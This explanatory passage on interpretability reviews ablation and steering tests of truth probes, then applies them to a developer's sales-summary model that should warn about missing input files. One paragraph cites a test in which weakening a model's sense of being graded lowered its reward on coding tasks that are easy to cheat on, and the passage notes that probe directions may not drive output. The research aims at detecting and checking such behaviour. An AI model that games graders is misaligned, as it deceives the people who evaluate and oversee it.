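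Removal tests on language models have given partial answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the internal features a truth probe relied on with those the model relied on to judge statements true or false. Removing features important to both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise finds that the parts of a model that encode a concept are causally separate from those that generate its output. A developer who finds "honesty" with a probe may therefore have found something with little influence on what the model writes.

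Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a direction instead of deleting it. Ying and colleagues shifted a small Llama model along truth directions specific to one kind of statement, and most of these shifts made the model slightly more confident in correct answers. Shifting it along the general truth direction made it slightly less confident, even though that direction was better for detecting lies across subjects.

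Weakening a model's internal representation of being graded is a separate way to check for reward-seeking. A commenter on the researchers' discussion post quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which describes such a test. The model earned less reward on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the representation did influence its behaviour. But the changes were mostly to style and presentation, and serious misbehaviour did not increase. Unlike the belief test, this test requires no invented documents, but it assumes that the weakened representation is of the grader and not of something that usually accompanies one.

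For the sales summary, removing the supposed representation of a missing input would be informative only if the model already warns about the missing file. If the warnings then stopped, the model was probably using that representation. If the model gives no warning, the developer would have to strengthen the representation and see whether one appears. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes both procedures for a different behaviour. Strengthening one direction produced the behaviour, and removing it cut the number of cases from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 cases. The developer would also need to test a random direction and include jobs in which all four files are present. If strengthening the representation produced warnings on those jobs too, it would only be making the model produce warnings whether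 or not a file was missing.
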